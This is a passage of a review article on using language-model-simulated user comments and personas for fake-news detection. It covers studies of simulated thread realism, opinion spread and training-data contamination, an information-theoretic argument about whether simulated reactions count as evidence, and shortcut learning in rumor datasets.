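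An artificial style does not necessarily make a detector less accurate. If the same model writes the comments on true and false stories, its excessive politeness appears under both, and a classifier trained on those comments can learn to ignore it. The style matters more if the classifier was trained on real comments and is then given generated ones, because it may treat politeness as a sign that commenters believe the story.

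### Threads with a realistic shape

*ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated threads with 9,817 real Reddit threads on subjects that included cameras, health and news. It used twelve measures, such as how often comments repeat the same idea, how often replies disagree, how deep the replies go and how much the comments vary in length. For each subject and measure, it compared 150 simulated threads with 150 real ones, and a simulator passed if neither of two statistical tests found a significant difference. Two samples of real threads compared in this way passed about 94% of the time.

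The researchers tested two existing simulators and one of their own. OASIS simulates a social network of agents, SynthPAI gives each commenter a personal profile, and the new method, ThreadPDG, plans a whole thread before writing it. Each simulator used three different language models. In a separate test, 436 people compared pairs of threads about the same post and tried to pick the real one. The researchers took the majority verdict on each pair.

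| Simulator | Measures passed, by subject and model | Comments that answer another comment | Pairs in which people could not distinguish the real thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 0–17% | 0% | 61.1% |
| SynthPAI | 0–17% | 85% | 58.7% |
| ThreadPDG | 17–100% | 47% | 78.7% |

In the real threads, 46% of comments replied to another comment. OASIS produced only direct replies to the post, yet in most pairs people failed to tell its threads from real ones. Readers apparently pay little attention to a thread's reply structure, whereas a graph network such as Bi-GCN processes it directly.

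In one of the paper's examples, a television streaming service had begun to block shared accounts. The simulated users kept saying that the app was "being weird", since it had worked the day before. The real users suggested different workarounds, described their own experience with them and argued, and one told the others to buy their own subscriptions.

ThreadPDG was much more realistic, but it relies on a real thread about the same post. It reads that thread, including the comments, and copies its reply structure and approximate comment lengths, so a detector could not use it on a story that nobody has replied to yet. It also writes up to three drafts and combines the branches that best match target values for realism. With GPT-5.4 mini, it passed 67–92% of the measures with up to three drafts but only 33–58% with one. With the older GPT-4o mini, it never passed more than 42%, even with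 three.

Variety is also hard to reproduce in a longer simulation. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents political leanings and activity levels taken from Twitter users who had discussed Italy's 2022 election. Over 21 simulated days, the agents formed a realistic network, but their posts varied less in tone and toxicity than the real ones. The researchers chose uncensored models, so safety training probably doesn't fully explain the lack of variety.

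### The right spread of opinion

A simulator could write convincing threads that don't reflect the public it is meant to represent. Researchers can check for this with survey data by giving a model a real respondent's description and comparing its answers with that person's. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using 31 questions from the World Values Survey and more than 70,000 pairings of American respondents with questions. Each description included up to eight attributes, including age, education, income and religion.

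The personas did not clearly improve the overall match with people's answers, and in many cases they made it significantly worse. Answers to most questions changed very little. The largest distortions affected a few questions and groups with few members in the survey. The two models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, are small, and larger ones may use the descriptions better. But adding attributes to a persona does not necessarily make a simulated person more accurate, and a crowd with more diverse personas may represent minorities less well.

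*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used three surveys about false claims, two from the United States and one from South Korea, with 1,571 participants in total. Participants had rated whether they believed claims about health, climate change or pandemic politics and whether they would share them. One claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The researchers gave language models each participant's demographic details, attitudes, media habits and information about the people they discussed these topics with, then asked the models for the same ratings.

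The simulated answers were modestly correlated with the real ones, but they tied belief too closely to sharing. Among people, the correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it ranged from 0.34 to 0.61, depending on the survey. People sometimes share a story to entertain friends or to show which side they are on. Choi and colleagues cite a finding by Pennycook and Rand that people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. A simulation in which only believers share would underestimate how far a false story can spread when people find it amusing or useful.

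People's profiles explained only 4% to 23% of the variation in their real answers, but much more of the variation in the simulated ones. The simulated answers depended too heavily on attitudes and behaviour and hardly at all on personal networks. Simulated people with similar profiles therefore probably agree about a claim more often than similar real people do. If so, adding more personas of the same type would add little to the crowd's range of opinion.

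### The reaction to a particular story

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, tested whether models could predict how particular communities reacted to particular news. From 207 Reddit communities, they collected posts linking to news articles about the coronavirus in 2020. They took up to five of the most upvoted direct replies to each post, which gave 9,947 reactions to 2,166 articles. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote one comment for each post. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every real and simulated comment, and the researchers then classified each tone as positive, negative or neutral/mixed.

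The models received either the article alone, the article and the community's name, or the article, the name, the community's description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step. Information about the community made the models clearly better at predicting which communities were generally more negative and which had more varied reactions.

The results were much weaker for individual posts. The table shows the rank correlation between real and simulated attitudes. The correlation is 1 if the posts are in the same order for both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

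| Information in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Article and community name | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Article, name, description and step-by-step reasoning | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Even a real comment cannot perfectly represent a whole community. The most upvoted real comment on each post had a correlation of 0.57 with the community's attitude, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the community's score included that comment. When the researchers replaced the top comment's tone with a random one half of the time, the correlation was 0.28, about the same as for most of the simulated comments.

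A simulator can match the overall rate of sarcasm in real comments without predicting which stories attract it. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 37% sarcastic comments when it had only the article, and 22% with the fullest prompt. But with the fullest prompt, the share of its comments whose tone matched any of the real reactions to the same post fell from 36% to 31%.

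Both models also wrote overly negative comments about news that the real community had not received negatively. A detector that used hostility as a sign of falsehood could therefore reject true stories. Adding a community's name improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's match with the real tones in 79 communities and worsened it in 85.

These results do not directly measure how well a simulation can identify false news. A negative comment may express grief or anger about a true event without doubting it, and the researchers did not separate true articles from false ones. A detector would also usually generate many comments, and their average could be more reliable than a single comment. But the low correlations suggest that a model may represent a community well in general and still predict its response to a new story poorly.

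Simulated users can also fail to adjust their reactions to the message they are answering. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had language models write the user's next message. Real users who replied disputed 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, disputed 27.1% of each.

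Luna's objections depended much more than real users' did on whether the chatbot was right, as judged by another language model. When the chatbot had endorsed a correct belief, Luna disputed it 16% of the time, compared with 58% when the belief was incorrect. Real users did so 7% and 12% of the time. Luna thus often argued against the belief that its imagined user was supposed to hold. In one conversation about black holes, the real user repeated a mistaken argument after the chatbot had endorsed it, while Luna pointed out the flaw.

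Huang found that another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users' sensitivity to being challenged, though all three disputed the chatbot much more often than people did. Conversations with a chatbot also differ from public threads. A simulated user who corrects false beliefs would be a poor imitation of someone who holds them, but might be more useful to a detector for that reason. When Luna objects to an endorsed belief, the likelihood ratio in favour of the belief being incorrect is about 3.6, compared with about 1.7 when a real user objects. Some of Luna's advantage may be circular, because the model that judged correctness is from the same family as Luna.

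### A simulated crowd of fact-checkers

In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) asked a simulated crowd for verdicts instead of comments. They used agents to repeat an earlier experiment that had human participants, using 70 political and social claims from 2022. Fifty agents received profiles based on those participants, including age, education, party and views on issues such as a border wall. Ten agents judged each claim. Each chose one web page from a list, received a summary of it and rated the claim on a six-level scale from "pants on fire" to "true".

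The researchers averaged the ten ratings and converted the result to true or false. They measured agreement within each crowd with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. In the table, the accuracy of a single rater is the average of the published figures for men and women, weighted by the number of men and women.

| Crowd | Claims judged correctly, out of 70 | Accuracy of a single rater | Agreement (alpha) |
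|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 agents | 67 | 93% | 0.881 |
| Gemma 2 agents | 62 | 88% | 0.933 |
| Mistral agents | 63 | 88% | 0.845 |
| People | 62 | 72% | 0.154 |

The Llama agents did best, but their lead over people was only five claims. They also had a considerable advantage, because they only had to choose among web pages that the human participants in the original experiment had found. The claims dated from 2022 and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so some of the published fact-checks may have been in the model's training data.

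The difference in agreement is much larger. If alpha replaces the correlation in the formula for the effective number of independent voices, ten Llama agents count as about 1.1 voices and ten people as about 4.2. This is only an illustration, because the formula requires the correlation between raters' errors, whereas alpha measures agreement between their ratings, which also rises when everyone is right.

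Comparing single raters with crowds avoids this problem. Combining ten people's ratings raised accuracy from about 72% to 89%, so their individual errors must have largely offset one another. Combining ten Gemma agents' ratings raised it only from about 88% to 89%. If ten raters who were each 88% accurate judged independently, and all the claims were equally difficult, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The Gemma agents must therefore have made mostly the same mistakes. They agreed with one another more than the Llama agents did, but judged five fewer claims correctly.

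Giving the agents different profiles did little to vary their judgements. Costabile and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between agents of different ages, genders, education levels or parties, whereas human accuracy varied significantly with age and gender. Using ten profiles was close to asking the same agent ten times. The agents' ratings were quite accurate, but a platform could have had most of the benefit from a single agent at a tenth of the cost.

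### Sensitivity to wording and design

A simulated crowd may also behave differently when a researcher changes something that should not matter. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Two agents played ten rounds, each with a persona who wanted to maximise their own payoff. The researchers wrote this persona either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list with the same meaning. With GPT-5.2, the agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a paragraph and 23.0% when it was a list.

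The size of the effect depended on the model. The largest difference across the persona formats tested was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, rewriting the personas from a list into prose also changed whom the agents answered or reposted. It substantially changed how strongly GPT-5.2 agents kept to others who shared their views, but hardly changed this for Claude agents.

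Composta and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant changes when they varied the language model, the initial network and the method of recommending posts. These results are compatible, because a simulation can be stable under one change and unstable under another. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in a companion paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, that researchers should test the design choices on which their own conclusion depends. They anticipate the objections that every empirical method is sensitive to such choices and that testing them all would take too many resources. They reply that other fields have developed standard checks for this reason, and that a modest claim needs fewer checks than advice on public policy.

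Researchers could easily adapt this test to a fake-news detector by rewriting every persona without changing its meaning, generating the comments again and counting how many verdicts change. Nobody can infer that number from a game. If a detector's verdict on a story depended on whether the personas were written in bullet points, the detector would be unreliable even if its average accuracy stayed the same.

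Telling a model whether a story is true can affect its reactions even more. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) showed four models 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines from fact-checking websites. They asked the models to imagine having emotions and choose their reaction on six scales, such as happy to unhappy and calm to angry. Each model did this once without a label and once, in a separate conversation, with a label stating that the headline was confirmed false or true.

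| Headlines | Negative reactions without a label | Negative reactions with a label | Positive reactions without a label | Positive reactions with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 57% | 13% | 15% | 68% |
| True | 41% | 44% | 27% | 30% |

Without labels, a negative reaction was weak evidence that a headline was false. Its likelihood ratio was 57/41, or about 1.4, which would raise the probability of falsehood from 50% to 58%. The researchers had not matched the headlines by subject, so the false ones may simply have described more alarming events. With labels, negative reactions were more common for true headlines than for false ones. Three of the four models reacted positively to most headlines labelled false, presumably because the label meant that an alarming event had not happened. The reactions of the fourth, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, changed much less.

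A detector does not supply such labels, because its task is to determine whether the story is true. But a model may recognise a famous hoax from its training data. It might then generate comments as if the story had been labelled, but generate alarmed comments about a new hoax of the same kind. A classifier trained on old, well-known stories could therefore learn the wrong relationship between the emotions in simulated comments and whether a story is true.

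AlDahoul and colleagues also repeated the test with personas that differed in age, race and gender. In 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons between Black and White personas, the models assigned the Black personas more negative reactions, and the difference persisted for headlines unrelated to race. Changing the mix of personas could therefore change the simulated crowd's reactions because of associations in the model, even if the corresponding real people would react alike.

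### Useful and realistic reactions

Defenders of simulation can reply that a detector needs useful reactions more than realistic ones. Real crowds supported many false rumours before anyone had debunked them, so a perfect imitation would reproduce their mistakes. Costabile and colleagues acknowledge that their agents failed to reproduce human diversity, but suggest that uniform judgements may be a strength in fact-checking, where a verdict should not depend on the checker's age or politics.

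This is a good defence of a system such as GenFEND, whose classifier can use any comments that appear more often under false stories, even if no real person would write them. The defence is weaker for a system that adds simulated replies to real ones, because differences between the two could distort the result. It does not apply when a platform wants to predict how far a story will spread or which groups will believe it.

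Agreement is also useful only when the shared judgement is right. If ten people disagree about a story, a platform can tell that the verdict is uncertain. Ten Gemma agents could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong, so their agreement should add little confidence to the verdict.

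## Whether a simulated reaction is evidence about a claim

A more basic doubt about simulated crowds is whether even one simulated reaction should count as evidence. Gu and colleagues describe early detection with AVOID as a form of "evidence generation". Nan and colleagues are more modest about GenFEND and call its comments "an educated imagination" of how different types of users might discuss a story. The difference matters because a reaction is evidence only if its probability depends on whether the story is true, and an imagined reaction may be equally probable either way.

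### Thirty doubters and one witness

Suppose a user posts: "A van has just hit a cyclist outside the bakery in Mill Lane." There is no photograph, and nobody else has reported the accident. A detector has a language model play thirty local users, and all thirty doubt the post. Some ask for a picture, and others wonder why the police have said nothing. A sceptic can argue that these comments are no reason to disbelieve the witness:

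1. A language model computes each comment from the story, its own weights (the numbers it learned in training) and random sampling.
2. The random sampling, including any random choice of personas, does not depend on whether the story is true.
3. No step in the process observes the event.
4. So for a given story and model, the comment is equally probable whether the story is true or false.
5. The comment is therefore not evidence for anyone who has already taken the story and the model's knowledge into account.

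A user who posts about a collision may have seen it or invented it. If the post is worded identically in both cases, the model simulating the comments receives the same input. Thirty doubting comments are therefore equally likely whether the post is true or false, so their likelihood ratio is 1. If 80% of posts like this are true, the probability that this one is false is 20% both before and after the simulation.

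Suppose a detector instead treated the thirty comments as real, independent denials, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. It would multiply the odds that the witness was lying by 2³⁰, or about a billion, and classify the claim as almost certainly a lie. Generating more comments would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how often this model produces doubtful comments about this text.

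A real reply, by contrast, can be evidence about whether a post is true, because the event or its absence can influence what the person writes. Suppose a bakery employee reads the post and would contradict it 50% of the time if it were false, but only 5% of the time if it were true, because they had missed the accident. A contradiction would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the probability that the post is false from 20% to 71%.

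### The argument in symbols

Information theory expresses the fourth step as

I(truth; comment | story, model) = 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given". Uncertainty itself is called entropy, and *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) explains it as the average surprise of the possible outcomes:

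H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy H is 1 bit for a story that is equally likely to be true or false, and 0.72 bits for the accident post, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Finding out whether the bakery employee contradicts the post lowers the 0.72 bits to 0.57 on average, so the mutual information is about 0.16 bits, compared with zero for the simulated comments.

The argument rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a program computes a result from some data and has no other access to the world, the result cannot contain more information about the world than the data did. In this case,

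I(truth; comment) ≤ I(truth; story and model)

The story, model and comment together contain the information in the story and model plus whatever the comment adds. The comment adds none, and it cannot contain more information alone than all three do together, so it cannot contain more than the story and model.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to a language model's successive steps. The model's internal representation of a prompt contains no more information about the right answer than the prompt does, and its output contains no more than the internal representation. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes a similar point about sampling. Randomness can change what a program explores, but it adds no information about the world unless something in the world influences the randomness.

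The inequality allows I(truth; comment) to be greater than zero. Someone who had not read the accident post could learn from the thirty doubters that it probably lacked detail, and posts without detail may be false more often. But that person would be learning indirectly about the post's wording.

### Knowledge the classifier lacks

Defenders of simulation can reply that the classifier is in a similar position. It has the story, but it may lack much of what the language model learned in training. Suppose Mill Lane has been closed to vehicles since 2019 and the language model learned this from local news. A simulated resident might object that no van can get in. If the closure has a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability that the post is false should rise from 20% to 43%.

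This reply is consistent with all the premises. The argument is only that comments are useless to someone who has already taken the model's knowledge into account, and a small classifier has not. For such a classifier, I(truth; comment | story) can be greater than zero, just as a quotation can inform someone who has not read the book.

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of old knowledge that helps with new claims. In November 2025, a claim circulated that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A language model's response could include the facts that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. In December 2025, people shared a story that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Simulated users would probably mock this unless the model had the information that Scarborough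 cancelled its fireworks in 2022 to avoid distressing a walrus.

In both cases, the evidence is a fact that the model learned before anyone simulated a reaction. If all thirty simulated residents mention that Mill Lane is closed to vehicles, the probability that the post is false should still be 43%, because they are all repeating the same fact. A detector could also query the model directly for relevant facts. The model's knowledge will seldom show whether an accident happened this morning, because its training ended earlier.

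### Usable information

A comment can also help by supplying an inference that the classifier could not make. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, because a computer with unlimited power could decode it. But someone with limited computing power can learn almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. Decryption therefore adds usable information, even though it adds no information in the ordinary sense.

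Xu and colleagues measure this for a particular family of prediction methods, V. They take the method in V that makes the best predictions of Y without seeing X, and the one that makes the best predictions with X. The usable information is the difference in their average surprise:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing X can increase it, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

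Suppose the headline and body of every story each mention either "morning" or "evening", and a story is true exactly when the two match. A classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word does no better than chance, because each word is equally common in true and false stories. The story therefore contains 0 bits of usable information for that classifier. If a simulated reader comments that the times do not match, the classifier gains a full bit. A more capable classifier could have extracted that bit from the story alone.

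*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a reasoner that has learned from limited data. This applies to fake-news detection, where classifiers often train on only a few thousand labelled articles. A comment that states a contradiction openly may let a classifier learn a pattern from far fewer articles than it would otherwise need.

The premises are also true on this reply, but a comment doesn't have to contain new information to be useful. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reconciles the two positions by arguing that more computation can improve access to the information in the inputs but cannot add to it. If the accident post contains no contradiction and the model has no information about Mill Lane, there may be very little to infer by simulating users.

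Usable information is also an average, so comments can still make the prediction worse for a particular story. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure can be negative for a single case, which means the predictor would have done better without the input. This would happen if the thirty doubters led the classifier to give a true accident report a lower probability of being true.

### Personas drawn from real comments

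AVOID builds its personas from comments that real people wrote about earlier stories. This makes Premise 1 false, because the earlier comments are an additional input. They may show, for example, that people in one community usually dismiss invented crime reports but believe genuine ones. A classifier without access to those comments could gain information from personas based on them.

The third premise still holds, because the earlier comments were about other stories and contain no observation of Mill Lane this morning. Once a detector has accounted for the story, the model and those comments, a simulated reaction again adds no evidence about the claim. A persona can reproduce residents' habits of reacting, but real residents would also react differently because some of them had been nearby.

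Gu and colleagues found similar proportions of attitudes in real and simulated comments. On PolitiFact stories, 36.1% of real comments and 31.5% of simulated ones were negative, compared with 5.8% and 3.7% on GossipCop stories. These averages show that the personas captured something about each audience, but they do not show that the negative comments appeared under the right stories. When Wen and colleagues tested reactions to individual news posts, the models matched real communities only weakly.

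### Agents that search

An agent that can search the web brings in information from outside the story and the model, so the third premise no longer holds. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* makes the same distinction between closed systems, which only reuse what a model contains, and open systems, which receive signals from outside. AVOID's verifiers are open systems because they can use fact-checking tools.

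In this case the evidence is what the agent found. Suppose a verifier finds an ambulance log that records a collision in Mill Lane. The log is strong evidence for the post's claim, and would be equally strong if the program had retrieved it without simulating anyone. If thirty agents cite the log, the detector still has only one log. The agents' comments add nothing unless they help the classifier interpret the log, which would again be a gain in usable information.

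Search helps only if it finds something relevant. DELL has an expert that adds Wikipedia passages about the people and organisations in a story. This expert scored lower than a version with the generated comments but no added analysis, on both PHEME (macro F1 of 0.779 versus 0.790) and LLM-mis (0.897 versus 0.915). Wikipedia passages about a person seldom settle whether a new story about that person is true.

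An agent that searches for a story from PolitiFact or GossipCop may also find the verdict that the detector is supposed to predict, because the labels in these datasets come largely from published fact-checks. This would be a good way to check an old story, but we would learn little from it about how the detector would handle a story that nobody has checked.

### Other explanations for the reported gains

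Simulated comments have raised detectors' scores in several experiments. None of the four replies depends on the crowd itself being informative, and the gains could have at least three simpler causes.

Simulated reactions may improve detection only because generating them takes extra computation. A system that writes thirty comments processes a story far more than one that reads it once, and a written analysis might help just as much. Gu and colleagues tested a detector called ARG, in which a language model explains its reasoning about a story and a smaller model uses the explanation. ARG's accuracy was 0.926 on PolitiFact, 0.852 on GossipCop and 0.908 on Weibo. GenFEND, which uses thirty simulated readers, was less accurate on PolitiFact and about equally accurate on the other two. Simulated readers therefore had no clear advantage over a plain explanation, although the two systems also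 differ in other ways.

Wan and colleagues made a more direct comparison by removing the simulated replies from DELL and keeping its analyses of the article. The table shows how many of about 100 test articles each version classified correctly.

| How DELL combined its experts | PHEME, with replies | PHEME, without | LLM-mis, with replies | LLM-mis, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 81 | 79 | 93 | 90 |
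| All experts | 81 | 80 | 93 | 91 |
| Experts with confidence scores | 82 | 79 | 92 | 88 |
| Experts chosen for each article | 82 | 81 | 90 | 89 |

The replies helped in all eight comparisons, but by only one to four articles. The comparisons also use the same test articles, so they are far from independent. Removing the replies also removed the graph network and the two experts that analyse replies, so the replies themselves may account for only part of the difference.

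Averaging is another possible cause. If 60% of a model's answers express doubt about a particular false story, a majority vote of eleven answers is more likely to catch it than a single answer. Nan and colleagues used a setting that made the answers nearly deterministic when they asked language models for a direct verdict, but one that made the answers vary when they asked for comments. The thirty varied comments that the model read before its verdict may therefore have reflected its overall tendency better than a single answer would. The same model wrote the comments and gave the verdict, so the comments cannot have added any knowledge that it lacked.

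Simulated users who answer one another might do better than a simple average, but theoretical results disagree. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that update their beliefs after seeing other agents' answers. In this model, an agent's belief in the correct answer stays the same on average from one round to the next (a martingale), so most of the benefit of using several agents comes from majority voting. The paper's experiments also showed almost no change between rounds.

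*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a competing theory that discussion can beat a vote if at least one answer is strongly consistent with the truth and the others can build on it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds that more varied first answers raise the chance of success from the start. It also proves that agents' beliefs improve on average if they report their confidence and tend to be more confident when they are right. Long simulated threads such as DELL's are therefore most likely to help when one user makes a good objection and the others recognise it. Further discussion would probably achieve little in the Mill Lane thread, where users have only the post to go on.

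### Memory of old stories

The remaining explanation is that the language model's training data included text about the story, which researchers call contamination. A model trained on reports debunking a hoax can generate sceptical comments about it, and a classifier will learn that scepticism predicts falsehood. The method would then perform much better on old stories than on new ones.

He and colleagues measured contamination in fact-checking. They gave six language models a claim and asked each to write a fact-checking article from memory. Another model extracted the evidence from this article and from the one professional fact-checkers had published. The researchers then paired the pieces of evidence and scored how closely they matched. They counted a claim as potentially contaminated if the score passed a threshold on three different similarity measures.

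They applied this to 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. GPT-5.2's training data ended in August 2025, yet 17% of the claims were potentially contaminated for it. The highest figure was 29%, for Qwen3.5, whose cut-off date is unknown. Many of the claims, like the one about the walrus, were new only in their wording.

The models then checked the claims using web searches. All six did better on the contaminated claims, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap, with a macro F1 of 0.612 on contaminated claims and 0.499 on the rest. Contamination also changed which model ranked first. Part of the gap may instead arise because claims about well-documented facts are easier to check, even without remembering them. The researchers found the two groups of claims similar in topic and style, but the groups could still differ in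 difficulty.

The experiments with simulated comments used much older stories. PHEME's events date from 2014 and 2015, and the collection that includes PolitiFact and GossipCop appeared by 2020, whereas all the language models in GenFEND, DELL and AVOID are more recent. The models clearly had not memorised most of the verdicts, or at least could not use them, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored a macro F1 of only 0.603 on GossipCop when asked directly. But GenFEND's gain over BERT was about 3% of the test articles on both Weibo21 and GossipCop, so having memorised a few dozen stories in each could account for much of it.

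### Controls that would separate the explanations

Four experiments would help to show where the gains come from:

- **Plain explanations of equal length.** The same model writes an analysis of the story as long as all the comments together. If the detector does equally well with it, the benefit comes from the extra computation or the model's knowledge, and there is no need to imitate a crowd.
- **Comments without personas.** The model writes the same number of comments with the same amount of randomness, but without descriptions of users. If the score stays the same, averaging is enough and the personas contribute nothing.
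- **Comments swapped between stories.** During both training and testing, each story receives comments that the model wrote for a different one. Any gain that survives cannot come from a reaction to the story. It may come from the larger network that processes the comments.
- **Stories newer than the model.** If the gain disappears on stories that appeared after the model's training, memory was probably responsible for it.

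The published tests of the three systems cover only part of this list.

| Control | GenFEND | DELL | AVOID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanations | No | Partly: removed the replies but kept the analyses, without matching length | Partly: compared with ARG |
| No personas | No: fewer types of persona | No: personas from one party only | Yes: accuracy fell |
| Swapped comments | No | No | No |
| Newer stories | No | No | No |

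When Nan and colleagues gave GenFEND fewer types of persona but kept the number of comments at thirty, its scores fell, which suggests that variety matters as well as averaging. AVOID's loss of accuracy without personas also suggests this, although its personas contain information from real comments too. Wan and colleagues paired comments with the wrong articles, but only to check that a language model rated the correct pairs as more relevant. They did not give the mismatched comments to a detector.

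Nan and colleagues also tested GenFEND with real comments in place of the generated ones. BERT's macro F1 was 0.781 on Weibo21 and 0.839 on GossipCop with real comments, compared with 0.793 and 0.846 with generated comments. Real commenters can have information about an event that a model lacks, so the generated comments' small advantage must come from something other than knowledge of the event. One likely reason is that the real comments left most of GenFEND's thirty comment slots empty.

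Testing on newer stories does not guarantee a test free of contamination, since He and colleagues found contamination even in claims that appeared after a model's training. They therefore kept only claims for which none of the six models could reproduce the evidence on any of the three measures. This left 154 of the 901 claims, and the best macro F1 on them was 0.559. A detector that uses simulated comments would need to be tested on many more apparently uncontaminated stories before a gain of two or three percentage points could be distinguished from chance.

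How many of these controls a study needs depends on what it claims, as Ye and colleagues argue for social simulations in general. The existing experiments support the claim that adding generated comments can raise a detector's score on old collections, but not yet that the score rises because the simulated crowd reacts differently to true and false stories. Swapping the comments would be an easy first step, because the researchers already have them and would only need to retrain the classifier.

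## Detectors that learn shortcuts from crowd data

Detectors that use real comments need checks like those for simulated ones. A classifier can learn anything that separates true stories from false ones in its training data, including accidents of how researchers collected the stories. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that identified pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

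### Shortcuts, weak signals and manipulation

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, but fails on data that differ systematically from both. Researchers usually get test data from the same distribution by splitting one collection at random. A rule that works on the training data but fails on those test data has overfitted, because it depends on peculiarities of individual training examples. The rule that the designers intended would also work on the systematically different data.

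This definition suggests testing whether a crowd signal still predicts truth when the event, platform or period changes. If a certain kind of reply has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in one event and 1.2 in the next, it is weak evidence, but a detector can safely combine it with other evidence. If the ratio is 10 in one dataset and 0.5 in another, the pattern is a shortcut, even though it would give a much better score on the first dataset than the weaker signal would.

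*Investigating Rumor Propagation with TwitterTrails* (2014) proposes that claims on Twitter are more likely to be false if they attract more scepticism and spread less. The conjecture covers only Twitter, where an objection can be as prominent as the claim, while a comment on Facebook may quickly disappear beneath later ones. False rumours attracted more denials in Chile and slightly more in PHEME, which gives some support to the link with scepticism. But in the data of Vosoughi and colleagues, false stories reached more people than true ones. A detector that had learned to treat limited spread as a sign of falsehood would make systematic errors on that data.

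A detector can learn a shortcut without anybody trying to deceive it. Manipulation is deliberate, as when somebody organises hostile comments under a true story, and it can make even a valid signal misleading. A person who discovers a detector's shortcut can also exploit it to manipulate the result.

### Posts about the same event

Researchers build many rumour datasets from stories that a fact-checker has already judged. They search for posts that contain a story's keywords and give all of them the story's label. If they then split the posts at random, posts about each event end up in both the training and test data.

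In *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, Wu and Hooi (2022) found that the largest event in Twitter15 was the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labelled "true", and 78 contain his name. A classifier can therefore label test posts about his death correctly by learning that "paul walker" means "true", but that rule would not help it judge the next rumour about him. Over 70% of the posts in Twitter15 and Twitter16 belong to events with more than five posts that share keywords.

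Labelling by keyword also creates errors. Snopes judged a claim about the downed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because the picture was fabricated. In Twitter15, a post that linked to a genuine Reuters photograph has the same label, apparently because it contained similar keywords. A classifier that learns the keywords will repeat this mistake, and its answer will be scored as correct.

Thibault and colleagues tested how well a dataset's vocabulary predicts its labels by training a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words. The classifier predicted the labels unrealistically well in six collections of short claims, including Twitter15 and Twitter16, but not in PHEME. In another collection, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled false.

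Some posts in a random test set are almost copies of training posts. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, counted test posts that differed from a training post by only a few words. In Twitter15, 35 of the 149 test posts did, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. These near-copies cannot explain most of BERT's success, because it also classified 102 of the other 114 posts (89%) correctly. When the researchers tested it on the latest posts instead, it classified only 85 of 148 (57%) correctly. The rest of its advantage on the random split probably came from looser similarities, such as shared names and topics.

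### Dates, sources and thread size

A classifier can also exploit a post's date, which a tweet's identification number indicates. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, classified the posts in Twitter16 from the first three digits of these numbers alone and matched the best detectors of the time. This worked because the dataset's creators had collected different classes of posts from different periods.

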